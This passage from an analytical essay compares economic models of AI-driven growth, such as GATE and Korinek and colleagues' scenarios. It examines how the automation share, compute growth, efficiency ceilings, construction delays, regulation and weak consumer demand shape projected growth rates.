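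We can see how the main settings affect growth in a simplified version. Suppose that AI has all the computing power it needs for tasks it can do, so that people's remaining tasks are the only bottleneck, and that displaced workers stop working. If f is the share of tasks that AI can do and ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total labour input (human and AI) grows at

[ε/(1−ε)] × (yearly rise in f)/(1−f)

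O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. *GATE* cites studies in which better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Together, these trends increase effective training compute roughly tenfold each year. The first row of the table assumes that this pace continues, with a FLOP gap of six, ε = 0.5 and AI starting at 10% of tasks.

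| Setting | Growth of labour input when AI can do 55% of tasks | When it can do 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 33% a year | 100% a year |
| FLOP gap of three | 67% | 200% |
| Effective compute grows tenfold every two years | 17% | 50% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 14% | 43% |
| T 1,000 times higher | 33%, three years later | 100%, three years later |

Output would grow more slowly than this at first, since other capital has to catch up. T determines when the acceleration happens, and the FLOP gap and the growth of computing determine its speed. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks instead, the rates in the starting case would double, although GATE's builders expect worker reallocation to have only a modest effect on growth in the full model.

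Growth accelerates in every row because the same number of tasks is automated each year while fewer remain for people. This depends on automation rising linearly until it reaches 100%, as it also does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. If the share left to people instead fell by a constant percentage each year, the formula would give a constant growth rate. Changing T or the FLOP gap while keeping automation linear does not test the assumption that produces the acceleration.

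Several ceilings constrain growth later. Efficiency in chips and software has an upper limit, and the speed of progress falls in proportion to the remaining distance to that limit on a logarithmic scale. If the limit is 1,000 times today's efficiency, progress has lost a third of its speed after a tenfold improvement and two thirds after a hundredfold one. A logistic slowdown would have reduced speed by only 1% and 10% at those points, so GATE's version slows growth much earlier. Heat also limits usable computing to 2 × 10^38 operations a year. That is the capacity of nearly seven quadrillion of today's leading chips, so this limit won't matter for a long time.

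*GATE* leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI. Once efficiency and computing power have reached their ceilings, only ordinary capital can still grow, and its returns diminish. GATE therefore can't produce a lasting singularity under any settings, but growth may exceed 30% for years before the ceilings matter.

### Delays that the models simplify

In GATE, building faster costs more, but a planner willing to pay can build at any speed. Real construction also takes a minimum time. The paper cites 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory. If output doubles every year, the economy is about four times as large by the time the factory opens. A high cost of expansion and a fixed waiting time may fit past data equally well, but only the waiting time sets a minimum length for the feedback loop.

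The planner's perfect foresight has the opposite effect. He invests heavily before AI can do much because he knows that it will. Real investors don't know T, and *GATE* has an optional setting in which they learn about it gradually and may invest less. Another option accounts for weak incentives to fund research, since a company that discovers a better algorithm bears the whole cost while competitors who copy it share the benefit. If this halves research spending, software progress slows by 29% when λ is 0.5 and by half when λ is 1. Korinek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the government pays for research, at 3.5% of GDP in 2024 and slightly more each year.

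None of these models includes regulation that responds to AI. Sytsma assumes that Agent World has solved its safety problems and faces no major policy constraints or transition costs, and presents the result as an upper bound. A safety review that delayed each new model by six months would make growth arrive later. A law that permanently reserved a tenth of all tasks for people would end the acceleration, because at an elasticity of 0.5 even unlimited AI could then raise labour input only tenfold.

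Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and consider most of them unlikely to be decisive. They think explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. They leave open questions such as how strictly governments will regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks will hold back production and how quickly automation can happen. Their judgement about regulation deserves particular weight because it is the only one of these delays that could last for as long as governments want.

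### Who would buy the output

All five models calculate what the economy can produce and assume that somebody buys it. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that workers who lose their jobs normally spend less, which could put others out of work too. Korinek and colleagues accept that their model leaves out this effect.

The extreme scenario shows how large the problem might be. For every $100 of output without AI, workers receive $60 and owners of capital receive $40. With AI, output is $132, workers still receive about $60, and owners receive about $72. If workers spend 95% of their income on consumption and owners spend half, consumption rises from $77 to $93. The amount left over also rises, from $23 to $39, and investors have to spend it on new capital for firms to sell everything they make.

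As the earlier calculation showed, this scenario needs far more investment than that. While the building boom lasts, the economy is more likely to run short of goods than of buyers. But unemployment in the scenario is already 12%, and 18% among cognitive workers, whose total wages have fallen by 31%. If firms cancelled their data centres because they doubted that anyone would pay for the services, consumer spending and investment would fall together, and output would drop well below what the economy could produce.

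Governments could replace some of the lost spending. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' incomes at the level they would have had without AI and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AGI causes mass unemployment, a wealth tax and a universal basic income would be needed to sustain demand. These policies would also help sustain GDP growth, although O'Neill and colleagues oppose making growth a goal in rich countries.

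If wages fell close to zero, nearly all income would go to owners. The answer to Hammond's objection about demand applies here too, because consumption grows as fast as output as long as owners keep investing a fixed share of their income. It is a bigger problem for the models if owners gradually lose interest in investing as they become richer, since even a slowly falling saving rate can prevent a singularity.
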